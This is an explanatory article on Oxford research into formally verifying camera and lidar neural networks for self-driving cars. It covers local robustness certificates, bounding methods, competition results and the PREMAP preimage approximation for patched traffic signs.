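# Formal verification of neural perception for autonomous vehicles at Oxford

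## The Oxford programmes and the safety question they address

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets its specification. Chip makers and software companies have long used it to check processors and conventional programs. Since about 2016, researchers at the University of Oxford have been extending it to the neural networks that interpret camera and lidar data for self-driving vehicles. The usual methods for checking code are hard to apply to these networks because their behaviour comes from numerical weights learned from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

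In a typical result, the researchers take one image of a road scene, define a set of slightly altered versions of it, and prove that the network gives all of them the same label. Taken alone, the proof establishes little about the car's safety, because it covers one component and one image, while passengers and pedestrians depend on the whole vehicle over whole journeys. It can still serve as one step in a longer argument about the vehicle, and its usefulness there depends on the network's role in the vehicle.

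### The parts of a driving system

Cameras on a self-driving vehicle produce colour images. Lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. It produces a point cloud, a set of points in three-dimensional space that each mark where a pulse hit something. Many vehicles also carry radar, which uses radio waves and works better in rain and fog.

Perception software then interprets the data. A perception network is a neural network that turns camera or lidar data into labels ("red light"), object positions ("pedestrian, 20 metres ahead") or, in some designs, a steering command. Sensor fusion combines data or decisions from several sensors into one estimate of the scene. Tracking links these estimates over time, so that a pedestrian who appears in successive frames is treated as one object with a speed and direction. Planning software chooses a path and speed, and control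 software converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Engineers can build these stages in different ways. In *When to trust a self-driving car…* (2019), Marta Kwiatkowska, the Oxford computer scientist whose group did most of the verification work, described a mixture of old and new technologies in which deep learning (neural networks with many layers) takes a growing share. In a modular vehicle, neural networks do much of the perception, and other software uses their labels as inputs. An end-to-end controller replaces the whole chain with one network. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) studied such controllers, which map raw pixels from a front-facing camera directly to a steering instruction. The usual example is PilotNet, a lane-keeping network that the chip company NVIDIA trained on recordings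 of human drivers.

The usefulness of a proof depends partly on whether the vehicle's design is modular or end-to-end. In a modular vehicle, the correct label is usually easy to state, such as "red" for a red light, but several stages separate that label from the car's motion. An end-to-end network's output controls the wheels almost directly, but several steering angles may be acceptable at the same moment, so it is harder to specify what the proof should establish.

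### What a certificate covers

The basic definition in the Oxford work comes from *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016). The paper starts from the fact that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense. Nobody can write down, in terms of pixel values, exactly which images show a stop sign. Ideally, the network would agree with a human observer, but a computer cannot check that directly.

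Their substitute was to ask for stability. Let x be an image, treated as a long list of numbers, and let f(x) be the label that the network gives it. The user chooses a distance d small enough that any human would give the same label to every image within that distance of x. Those images form the region

η = { y : ‖y − x‖ ≤ d }

where ‖y − x‖ is some measure of how far apart the two images are, such as the largest change to any single number. The network is safe at x, in the sense that Huang and colleagues gave the word, if f(y) = f(x) for every y in η. Most researchers now call this property local robustness, and a region such as η a perturbation set. The set need not be a simple ball around the image. Huang and colleagues also had in mind scratches, changes of camera angle and changes of lighting, provided that someone can describe them mathematically.

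A certificate here is a proof that the property holds for every input in the perturbation set, not a regulator's approval. Testing cannot provide such a proof because there are far too many inputs to check. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels consists of 37,632 numbers, each between 0 and 255. If each number can stay the same, rise by one or fall by one, there are up to 3 to the power 37,632 possible images, a figure with almost 18,000 digits. A single misclassified image among them disproves robustness, but a test that finds none has covered only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

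Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, therefore have to analyse whole sets of images together. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property is true. A sound verifier may still return "unknown", in which case the network may not be robust, or it may be robust but the method was too coarse to prove it.

Even a sound proof of local robustness is limited by how the property is defined. The verifier doesn't check that all the images in the set deserve the same label, because the user supplies that assumption. The definition also doesn't require the label to be right, so a network that mistakes a cyclist for a signpost in every nearby image still satisfies it.

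The certificate also doesn't cover images outside the set, and a vehicle will encounter many of them. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a network was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal gave the example of a steering network whose training images all came from highways. Given a picture of a dirt track, it will still return a steering angle, and nothing in the angle shows that the road is unfamiliar. For problems like this, Oxford researchers have also used statistical guarantees, which are estimates of a probability, made by repeated sampling, with a stated margin of error.

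### From a wrong label to a hazard

Traffic lights illustrate the difference between a wrong output and a hazard, meaning a situation in which the vehicle could hurt someone. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the network that won a public competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard camera images. Its accuracy was above 90%. On average, their search program had to alter only 4.85 of the 37,632 numbers in an image to change the label. They then tried to produce false greens. Of 1,000 test images, the network initially gave about 500 a label other than green, and the program changed all of those labels to green. In some cases, altering a single pixel made the network label a red light as green, once with 95% confidence.

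Suppose this happens in a car moving at 30 miles per hour, or about 13 metres a second. If the network processes ten frames a second and mislabels one, the car travels 1.3 metres before the next correct label, and tracking software that waits for several frames to agree will discard the error. If the false green lasts two seconds, the car travels 27 metres and may well be in the junction, although a stationary car ahead might have made the planner brake anyway. If the car does enter the junction, whether anyone is in danger depends on the crossing traffic.

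How long an error lasts therefore matters a great deal, and a result on one stored image cannot show this. Kwiatkowska's 2017 article *Are we safe in self-driving cars?* gives the example of a photograph of a red light in Oxford that a widely used object detector labelled as an oven after researchers added 11 white pixels. When they printed the altered image and photographed it from several angles and distances, the detector still mislabelled it. This is some evidence that errors can persist, though the images were photographs of a print, not frames from a car approaching a junction.

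A car can run a red light even when every label is stable and correct, because the planner braked too late or the road was wet. It can also cross safely despite a brief wrong label, so the labels alone don't determine whether the crossing is safe.

Engineers call an operation closed loop when the network's output moves the vehicle and so changes what the network receives next. A slightly wrong steering command shifts the car in its lane, the next image comes from the new position, and the error may shrink or grow from there. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) warned in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* that a safety estimate based on images from another controller's driving may be inaccurate, because each image depends on all the decisions before it and the controller under test might rarely reach the same positions.

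A safety claim about the whole vehicle has to cover all of this. In her 2019 lecture, Kwiatkowska gave the example of a claim that a car's chance of crashing within the next hour is below 0.001. This claim specifies a vehicle, a period and an outcome that matters to people. To be usable, it would also need an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. Local robustness does not specify any of these four elements.

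The early Oxford work can give a more optimistic impression. Huang and colleagues wrote that, in both modular and end-to-end designs, the safety of a decision reduces to the correct behaviour of a learned component. This is reasonable if a decision is a label on one image, as they meant it, but it does not extend to the motion of the car, and researchers outside Oxford objected to that extension. *Case Study* (2019), an attempt to verify a small part of the problem for an autonomous racing car, notes that a safe network does not immediately imply a safe system. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) goes further and dismisses limits on a network's outputs as too simplistic to capture the safety of a robot. It instead computes the starting states from which a lidar-guided robot provably avoids collisions, which requires a model of the robot's dynamics,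 its surroundings and the lidar as well as the network.

Kwiatkowska's own later position is close to theirs. In *Safety verification for deep neural networks with provable guarantees* (2019), she called the safety assurance process complex and presented safety at a point as one part of it.

### The Mobile Autonomy grant and what followed

Mobile Autonomy, a five-year research programme that began in 2015, supported much of the early verification work. It was funded by a grant (EP/M019918/1) from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. Paul Newman led the programme, with Ingmar Posner, Niki Trigoni and Kwiatkowska as co-investigators. Newman and Posner worked in Engineering Science, and Trigoni and Kwiatkowska in Computer Science. In *Mobile Autonomy*, the Oxford Robotics Institute described the programme as covering ground-based robots of all kinds,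 from personal transport to warehouses and farms. The plan was to tie strands of the research to physical machines, such as a self-driving car, so that the parts would have to work together.

One theme of the programme was Safety, Trust and Integrity. *Mobile Autonomy Programme Grant*, from the University of Oxford, describes the theme's goal as a verification and validation framework to guarantee that the robots met their design objectives, from safety and trust to energy use. The team planned to integrate this framework with the sensing, vision and planning technologies. It also hoped to generate software components that were correct by construction, meaning that the method used to build them from a specification ensures that they satisfy it.

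The theme's three selected publications, from 2017 and 2018, do not closely match that promise, since none is about verification. Two are about visual odometry, the estimation of a vehicle's movement from its camera images, and the third is about predicting how soft objects deform.

That selection understates the work, however, because the programme clearly supported research on guarantees for perception. Huang and colleagues acknowledged the grant for their verification method, and Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska acknowledged it for Kwiatkowska's part in the traffic-light tests. Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019) also acknowledged it in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, a study of lidar classifiers that lose some of their input points.

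Each of these three papers analyses a classifier on stored images or point clouds, with no planner and no moving vehicle. In September 2019, about four years into the grant, Kwiatkowska still listed scalability, probabilistic guarantees and correct-by-construction synthesis as future work. It seems that the theme produced methods for checking perception networks, but that the framework joining them to the rest of the robot remained an aim.

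The two preprints on uncertainty in driving are not documented outputs of the grant. The 2019 preprint, by Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, includes a note that no organisation supported the work, and the 2018 preprint has no funding statement. There is still an overlap in people, as the University of Oxford lists Rhiannon Michelmore (now Falconmore) and Matthew Wicker among Kwiatkowska's doctoral students. Yarin Gal, a co-author of both preprints, leads a separate machine learning group in Computer Science and is known for methods that estimate how uncertain a network is. Philip Torr's group, in Engineering Science, works on computer vision and has also contributed to neural network verification.

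Two later projects took up different halves of the original theme. Newman and Lars Kunze ran Sense-Assess-eXplain at the Oxford Robotics Institute, which aimed to build vehicles that can sense in bad weather, assess their own performance and explain their decisions. *Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX)* (Gadd, De Martini and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical car that locates itself less accurately by camera in heavy rain, so it switches to radar, slows down and tells the driver why. This is much closer to the behaviour of a whole vehicle than labelling a single image is. The project did not come with proofs, however, and the paper lists probabilistic guarantees and safety arguments for machine learning among the issues still pending or out of scope. According to the University of York's *Sense-Assess-Explain (SAX)*, the results included a large driving dataset and evidence that scanning radar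 can rival cameras and lidar in scene understanding.

Kwiatkowska continued the mathematical half in FUN2MODEL, a European Research Council project that started in October 2019. By March 2024, according to CORDIS's *From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning*, its researchers had developed robustness guarantees for ordinary neural networks and for Bayesian ones, whose weights are probability distributions. They had also found ways to approximate a preimage, the set of inputs that lead a network to a given output. Other work in the project added neural perception to game models of several interacting agents, with software that computes a strategy for each agent. These models finally combine perception and decision-making, although their agents are mathematical rather than real cars.

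## How a camera network's output is bounded over a set of images

To prove local robustness, a verifier needs an exact statement of the property. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give the usual one. The network f turns an image x into a score for each possible label, and the label with the highest score is its answer. If y is the correct label for x, and ε is a radius that the user chooses, the network is locally robust at x when

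arg maxᵢ fᵢ(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here fᵢ(x′) is the score for label i, and "arg max" means the label with the highest score. The images within distance ε of x form an ℓp ball, where p specifies how to measure distance. With p = ∞, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.01 contains every image in which each value differs from that in x by at most 1% of the range. With p = 2, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to a few values can count as much as a tiny change to thousands.

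Verifiers compute limits on the network's scores that hold for every image in such a ball. If the lower limit for the correct label is higher than the upper limit for every other label, the label cannot change. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof checker Lean, calls this an "infinite-to-finite" reduction, because checking a short list of inequalities is enough to cover infinitely many images. The hard part is finding limits tight enough for this comparison to succeed.

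### Interval bounds

A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by learned weights, adds the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The most common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(h) = max(h, 0).

Bound propagation pushes the whole set of inputs through these layers. In its simplest form, the verifier records only the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take. A small network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang's paper shows how this works and where it falls short. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which one can think of as an image with two pixels:

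z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y₁ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂)

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Suppose we want to prove that y₁ never exceeds 6.5. This is true because y₁ is at most 6, which it reaches when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. In a real network, we don't know the maximum in advance.

Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so z₁ and z₂ lie between 0 and 2. The interval method therefore gives an upper bound of 2 + 3 × 2 = 8 for y₁. This bound is correct but too high to prove the claim, so the verifier returns "unknown".

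The intervals don't capture that z₁ and z₂ depend on the same inputs. For z₁ to reach 2, x₂ must be 1, and for z₂ to reach 2, x₂ must be −1, so z₁ and z₂ can't both be 2, even though the intervals include that combination.

### Linear envelopes

A tighter method writes the limits as formulas in the inputs, which preserves this kind of dependence from one layer to the next. The formulas pass through the weighted sums without loss, and the only difficulty is the ReLU.

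Many ReLUs cause no trouble. If a neuron's total h is positive for every image in the set, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and if h is always negative, the output is always zero. A neuron is unstable if h can have either sign. Its graph then has a bend at zero, and the verifier encloses the bent graph between two straight lines. If h lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l) / (u − l)

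for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through zero with slope α, which the verifier can adjust to get the best result.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is ½h + 1. This gives

z₁ ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1

z₂ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1

Adding the first line to three times the second gives z₁ + 3z₂ ≤ 2x₁ − x₂ + 4. The last ReLU changes nothing, because z₁ + 3z₂ is never negative. The right-hand side is largest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where it equals 7.

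That is better than 8 but still above 6.5. The whole error arises because the upper line allows z₁ to be 1 at this corner, where its true value is 0. In a deep network, thousands of neurons may each add some error, and later layers can multiply it.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang used a version of the network with a second output, y₂, to prove an easier property, that y₁ is always at least as large as y₂. Loose bounds are enough for this because y₁ is never negative and y₂ is never positive.

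### Branch and bound

When the envelopes are too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases. In the example, it can split on the sign of x₁ + x₂, the input to the ReLU for z₁.

If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then z₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. With the same envelope for z₂ as before, y₁ is at most 2.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 3, which never exceeds 6. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then z₁ is 0 and y₁ is at most 1.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 3, which also never exceeds 6. Every input falls into one of these cases, so y₁ ≤ 6 everywhere, which proves the claim.

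The choice of neuron matters. If the verifier had split on x₁ − x₂ instead, the limit in the half where x₁ − x₂ is positive would still be 7, because the slack came from z₁. The verifier would have had two problems to solve instead of one, with no improvement in the overall limit.

Splitting a problem and bounding each part is called branch and bound, a method much older than neural network verification. A group around Philip Torr and Pawan Kumar at Oxford did much to establish it in this field. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), by Rudy Bunel, Torr, Kumar and colleagues, recast several published verifiers as forms of branch and bound, though some had looked quite different from one another. Reluplex, for example, was a solver for logical constraints, but it also split on ReLUs when it could not otherwise make progress. This shared view let the group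 recombine parts of the methods and cut the running time on their test problems. They also found that claims which are true or false by a wide margin are easy to settle, while close ones are much harder. The same is true of the small network, where intervals are enough to prove that y₁ is at most 8.5, but proving a limit of 6.5 requires a split.

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, extended this into a family of algorithms with a better way to choose splits. Their rule estimates how much splitting each unstable ReLU would improve the limit, and picks the one with the highest estimate. Splitting ReLUs is especially useful for images because the alternative is to split the range of an input, and an image has thousands of inputs, each of which may have little effect. With the new rule, the group could handle convolutional networks,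 the standard design for images at the time, on which earlier methods often failed.

Each split can double the number of cases, so splitting on 30 unstable neurons could produce about a billion. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so in practice the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

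Later verifiers processed each case much faster. Bunel and colleagues' methods used general-purpose optimisation software to compute many of their bounds. *Fast and Complete* (2020) replaced most of this with bound propagation on graphics processors, which can work on many cases at once. It also showed that splitting every neuron doesn't guarantee an answer, as earlier work had assumed it did, if the bounding method leaves out the condition that defines each case, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The verifier α,β-CROWN grew out of this research and builds such conditions into the propagation. Its developers, led from the University of Illinois, still cite the Oxford work as the source of their branch-and-bound framework.

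### What a certified distance means on a road sign

Kwiatkowska's group started with a different method. The verifier it presented in 2017 divided the neighbourhood of an image into a finite grid and searched it exhaustively, layer by layer. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) concluded that the verification techniques of the time either handled only small networks or relied on approximations.

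In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) then tried to find the maximum safe radius instead of seeking a proof for a fixed one. This radius is the distance from an image to the nearest one with a different label. They framed the search as a two-player game. One player picks a feature of the image and the other alters the pixels within it, looking for the smallest total change that alters the label.

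The search tightens both an upper and a lower limit on the safe radius. Any misclassified image it finds gives an upper limit. For the lower limit, it checks that closer points on a grid are classified correctly and uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the gaps between them. A Lipschitz constant is a number L such that the network's scores never change by more than L times the change in the image. If the grid is fine enough for the network's constant, no image between neighbouring points can be misclassified. The guarantee depends on this condition, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a tight constant is difficult to estimate.

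For one image of a German "keep right" sign, the method certified that no change up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.463 would cause a misclassification. The closest misclassified image it found was at a distance of about 3. The true safe radius lies between these two values, and a longer search could narrow this range.

These distances correspond to small changes in an image. The numbers in the image run from 0 to 1, so turning one pixel from black to white changes three numbers by 1 each and moves the image a distance of √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the certified ball. A change of distance 1.463 spread evenly over a colour image of 48 by 48 pixels moves each number by less than 2% of its range, which most people wouldn't notice.

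Ordinary events on a road change an image much more than this. If a medium grey image of that size gets 10% darker, it moves a distance of about 4.2. A white sticker that covers 5 by 5 black pixels moves an image about 8.7. The certificate doesn't cover these cases, but the network wouldn't necessarily fail in them. The misclassified image at a distance of 3 came from a deliberate search for the worst change, and most changes of that size may be harmless. Fog and camera movement also alter many pixels together in a particular pattern, which a ball of this kind describes poorly.

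In the group's earlier tests, altering a single pixel turned a red light into a "green" one. Changing one pixel from pure red to pure green moves an image an ℓ2 distance of √2, or 1.41, which is just inside the radius certified for the "keep right" sign. The certificate therefore rules out any failure from such a change for that sign and that network, but it doesn't cover the traffic light or other signs. Wu and colleagues found another sign whose label changed from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight" at a distance of only 0.88.

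### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The best evidence on current tools comes from an annual competition whose organisers run every program on the same problems with the same time limits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN came first. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, though many of these involve small networks unrelated to cameras. The table gives its results on five sets of image problems.

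| Task | Network | Numbers per image | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | VGG16, 138 million parameters | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | Residual networks, 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Vision transformers, 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Object detection | Reduced version of the detector YOLOv2 | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
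| German road signs | Binarised networks, 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The table suggests that the number of parameters, or learned numbers, in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The verifier proved every claim about the largest network but left more than a third of those about the tiny transformers undecided. Some of the VGG16 problems change only a single pixel, and such a small perturbation set probably leaves most neurons stable, so there is little to split. Transformers are a newer design and use more complicated nonlinear functions, which are harder to enclose. The results also depend on which problems were selected. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR and object detection sets, and it removed the easiest CIFAR problems to make those sets more demanding.

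The road sign results are the most relevant to driving, and they are poor. The networks store most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save computing power, and the best of them labels 96% of German test signs correctly. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 claims and proved none. The problems used three images per network, which is too few to estimate how common such failures are, but they show that a highly accurate network can have very little robustness.

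Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This result needs some caution because the designers of the problem set had removed the problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to detect. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the main track. Such errors can occur even when a verification method is sound on paper, because the program that implements it may have bugs or round numbers badly. α,β-CROWN had one such answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although a team at Stony Brook University built it in two months by having the AI coding tool Claude Code write it.

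Training networks to be easier to verify usually makes them less accurate. The competition report includes figures for one such network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. When each pixel value could change by up to 2/255, or just under 1% of its range, the network labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0%. For a version trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image, which is acceptable in a laboratory but too slow for a car that processes ten frames a second.

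Self-driving vehicles also need object detectors, which find each object in an image and draw a box around it, rather than give the whole image a single label. In the competition, a claim counted as proved if at least one box still predicted the same object with enough confidence. That is useful but weaker than a guarantee that every pedestrian is still detected in the right place. The images were also only 52 by 52 pixels, and a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains almost 400 times as many numbers.

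Researchers have also tried to bound the predicted box, by proving a minimum overlap between it and the correct box for every image in the set. *LipSSD* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that it covers only detectors of single objects and does not yet apply to large models and datasets. In tests, the paper's own method makes a detector less sensitive to attacks, but it provides no certificate.

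For segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on, certificates at realistic image sizes now exist. They don't come from branch and bound, however. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, note that even the leading competitions include only segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. These researchers, based in France, instead built the Lipschitz constant into the design of the network. If the constant L is known and the distance is ℓ2, the label of a pixel is certain to stay the same within a radius of

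(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

The network has to compute the scores anyway, so this certificate takes almost no extra computation. The method finds how many pixels could change at once by sorting them from most to least fragile and counting how many an attacker could change within the total distance allowed. Massena and colleagues certified street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from the Cityscapes dataset in less than 0.1 seconds each.

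The calculation is impressively fast, but it has two drawbacks. First, it assumes that an attacker could shift the scores of different pixels however they liked, which is usually impossible, so the result is pessimistic. Second, a given ℓ2 distance, spread evenly, changes each number less in a larger image. In an image of this size, a distance of 1 changes each number by about 0.06% of its range, which is less than a camera with 256 brightness levels can record.

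### Variation between training runs

The share of images that a verifier can certify also depends on chance. Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the seed. They stopped training each network at 99.4% accuracy, then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each.

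The networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images the verifier could certify varied widely between them. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, the average share was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The share varied less among networks that detect frost in images of Mars, where the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points.

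Some of this is due to the choice of radius. Nearly every image passes at a tiny radius and fails at a large one, so the networks can differ most at radii in between. The verifier also had only five minutes per image, and some networks may have been harder to verify rather than less robust. Le and Cao didn't test any driving task or any networks trained specifically for certification.

A developer might respond by training many networks and keeping the best one. The certificates for that network would be valid, since they apply to its actual weights, but it is less clear whether it would still outperform the others on new images. When Le and Cao split their test images in half, a digit network that did well on one half nearly always did well on the other. The link was much weaker for the Mars networks. If the developer retrains the network for a software update, the old certificates no longer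 apply, even if the accuracy hasn't changed.

### Why a certificate can preserve a wrong label

Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition of local robustness requires the network to assign the correct label y to every image in a ball around the input x. A misclassified image therefore fails, because x is itself in the ball. This definition can be checked on a labelled test set. On the road, y is unknown, so a verifier can check only the weaker property that the network's prediction stays the same across the ball, whether or not it is correct.

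For the small network, Kwiatkowska and Zhang proved that y₁ is at least as large as y₂ for every pair of inputs between −1 and 1. If y₁ is the score for "green light" and y₂ the score for "red light", red never scores higher than green anywhere in that square. If one of these inputs came from a red light, the proof would still be correct, and it would show that no change within the square could make red score higher. Likewise, a network that output "green" for every image would be robust at every radius.

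Certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer while the network is running, and Brau and colleagues note that no current method comes close to providing it. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of labelled test images that a network gets right and provably keeps right. The CIFAR-10 network above has a certified accuracy of 35.5%. It also mislabels almost 43% of its test images, and certified accuracy does not measure how many of those wrong labels are just as stable.

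## How much of a patched traffic sign's input space is safe

A local robustness certificate gives a yes-or-no answer, which is not very informative when something covers part of a road sign. Kwiatkowska and Zhang list signs that modern cars have misread, including one with an altered digit 3. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska, 2025) includes photographs of a sign with graffiti and another with a sunbeam across it. In each case, some pixels change a great deal while the rest stay the same.

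Researchers call this a patch attack, even when the cause is natural. The perturbation set contains every image that matches the original outside a fixed patch and has any colours inside it. A set this large often includes at least one pattern that changes the label. A verifier then reports that the network is not robust, whether one pattern in a billion changes the label or half of them do.

Kwiatkowska's group has therefore written programs that estimate what share of the patterns keep the correct label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented PREMAP, and Björklund and colleagues developed a faster successor, PREMAP2.

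### Bounding the safe set from inside and outside

Let C be the set of images to examine, and let O be the set of outputs in which the correct label has the highest score. The preimage of O is

f⁻¹(O) = { x in C : f(x) is in O }

For a patched sign, the preimage is the set of patch patterns with which the network still reads the sign correctly, and we call these patterns safe only in that sense. The exact preimage of a ReLU network is made up of flat-sided pieces, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. On a toy parking task with only two inputs, an exact method took more than 50 minutes, while PREMAP found an approximation in about a second.

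An under-approximation is a simpler set that lies entirely inside the preimage, so every input in it is safe. An over-approximation contains the whole preimage, so every input outside it gets a wrong label. PREMAP builds both from polytopes, flat-sided regions described by linear inequalities. An earlier version of the method, described in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (2023), produced only under-approximations.

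For example, the two-input network from the previous section has inputs between −1 and 1, and linear envelopes gave the limit y₁ ≤ 2x₁ − x₂ + 4. Suppose that an input is safe if y₁ is at most 5. Then every point with 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 must be safe. These points are an under-approximation of the safe region, and they fill 75% of the square of possible inputs.

For the over-approximation, we need a lower limit on y₁. Setting the slope α to 1 gives y₁ ≥ 4x₁ − 2x₂, so every point with 4x₁ − 2x₂ > 5 is unsafe. Removing those points leaves 98.4% of the square. The true safe share is 98.3%, so the over-approximation is already very close, unlike the under-approximation.

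Splitting on the sign of x₁ + x₂ improves the inner limit. The tighter formulas for the two halves produce two polygons that together fill 88.9% of the square. They contain just over 90% of the safe set, and PREMAP2 normally stops at 90% coverage.

### How the program enlarges the proved region

For an image, PREMAP2 starts the same way, by computing linear bounds over the whole set of patched images. It then adjusts the slopes of the envelopes to make the polytope as large as possible, whereas an ordinary verifier would choose slopes that give the best limit at the worst point.

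Computing the exact volume of a polytope with dozens of dimensions takes a lot of computation, so the program instead generates random patterns and counts how many fall inside the polytope. It also runs them through the network to count how many are safe. Dividing the first count by the second gives the approximation ratio, the estimated fraction of the safe set that the program has proved safe.

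If the ratio is below 0.9, the program takes the region with the most safe volume still unproved and splits it on the sign of one neuron's total, as in branch and bound. The original PREMAP chose the neuron that divided the samples most evenly. Björklund and colleagues tried ten rules for scoring neurons, in many combinations, and settled on a mixture of four that all measure how much error a neuron's envelope introduces.

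Fixing the sign of one neuron also restricts the values the others can take. PREMAP2 first works backwards from the split to tighten the limits for earlier layers and for the image itself, then updates those for later layers. The smaller ranges lead to tighter envelopes. Suppose a split requires x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 0, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ cannot be negative, so its range shrinks to between 0 and 1.

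Each split also divides the samples, so after many splits a region may contain very few. PREMAP2 then draws more, at first by generating random points and discarding those outside the region. When it has to discard too many, it switches to hit-and-run sampling, which starts at a point inside the region, picks a random direction, moves to a random point on that line within the region, and repeats from there.

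The program bounds both new regions and continues until it reaches the target ratio or runs out of time. A user can stop it at any point and keep the polytopes found so far. Björklund and colleagues switched off the improvements one at a time and found that the new rules for choosing neurons mattered most. Tightening the limits had only a minor effect because the extra computation used up much of the time it saved, especially in convolutional networks.

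### Proof and sampling

If a pattern satisfies all the inequalities of a polytope in the under-approximation, the network provably gives it the correct label, assuming the software has no bugs or rounding errors. An unrepresentative sample may lead to a poor split and a smaller proven region, but it cannot make an unsafe pattern count as safe.

The size of the region, however, is an estimate. Zhang and colleagues call their volume guarantees exact and prove that PREMAP never wrongly confirms a claim such as "at least 90% of these inputs are safe". But the proof assumes an exact volume, whereas their published algorithm compares an estimated volume with the target. Björklund and colleagues later acknowledged that the volumes are not exact.

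Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with the verifier α,β-CROWN on an image of a handwritten digit in which every pixel value could change by up to 0.04. α,β-CROWN ran out of time and returned "unknown". In three seconds, PREMAP found two polytopes that covered 100% of the set of possible images, according to a sampling estimate. Every image in those polytopes is safe, but the sample could have missed a small gap between them, so the result does not prove that the whole set is safe.

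PREMAP2 can add confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a new sample from the existing one, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the volumes, perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the results indicates how much the estimate depends on chance. With 2,000 samples, the 90% intervals were less than 1% wide for most tasks.

These intervals describe only the sampling error for one image and one patch position, and they can be too narrow when failures are rare. If all 2,000 sampled patterns are safe, every resample will contain only safe patterns, and the interval will have zero width. But if 0.15% of patterns were unsafe, about one in 20 samples of that size would contain no failures.

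### Results on German traffic signs

Patches are difficult because the number of unstable neurons rises quickly with patch size. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, PREMAP needed less than three seconds to cover every pattern in a central patch of 3 by 3 pixels. For a 4 by 4 patch, it had covered only 43% of the safe patterns after more than eight minutes.

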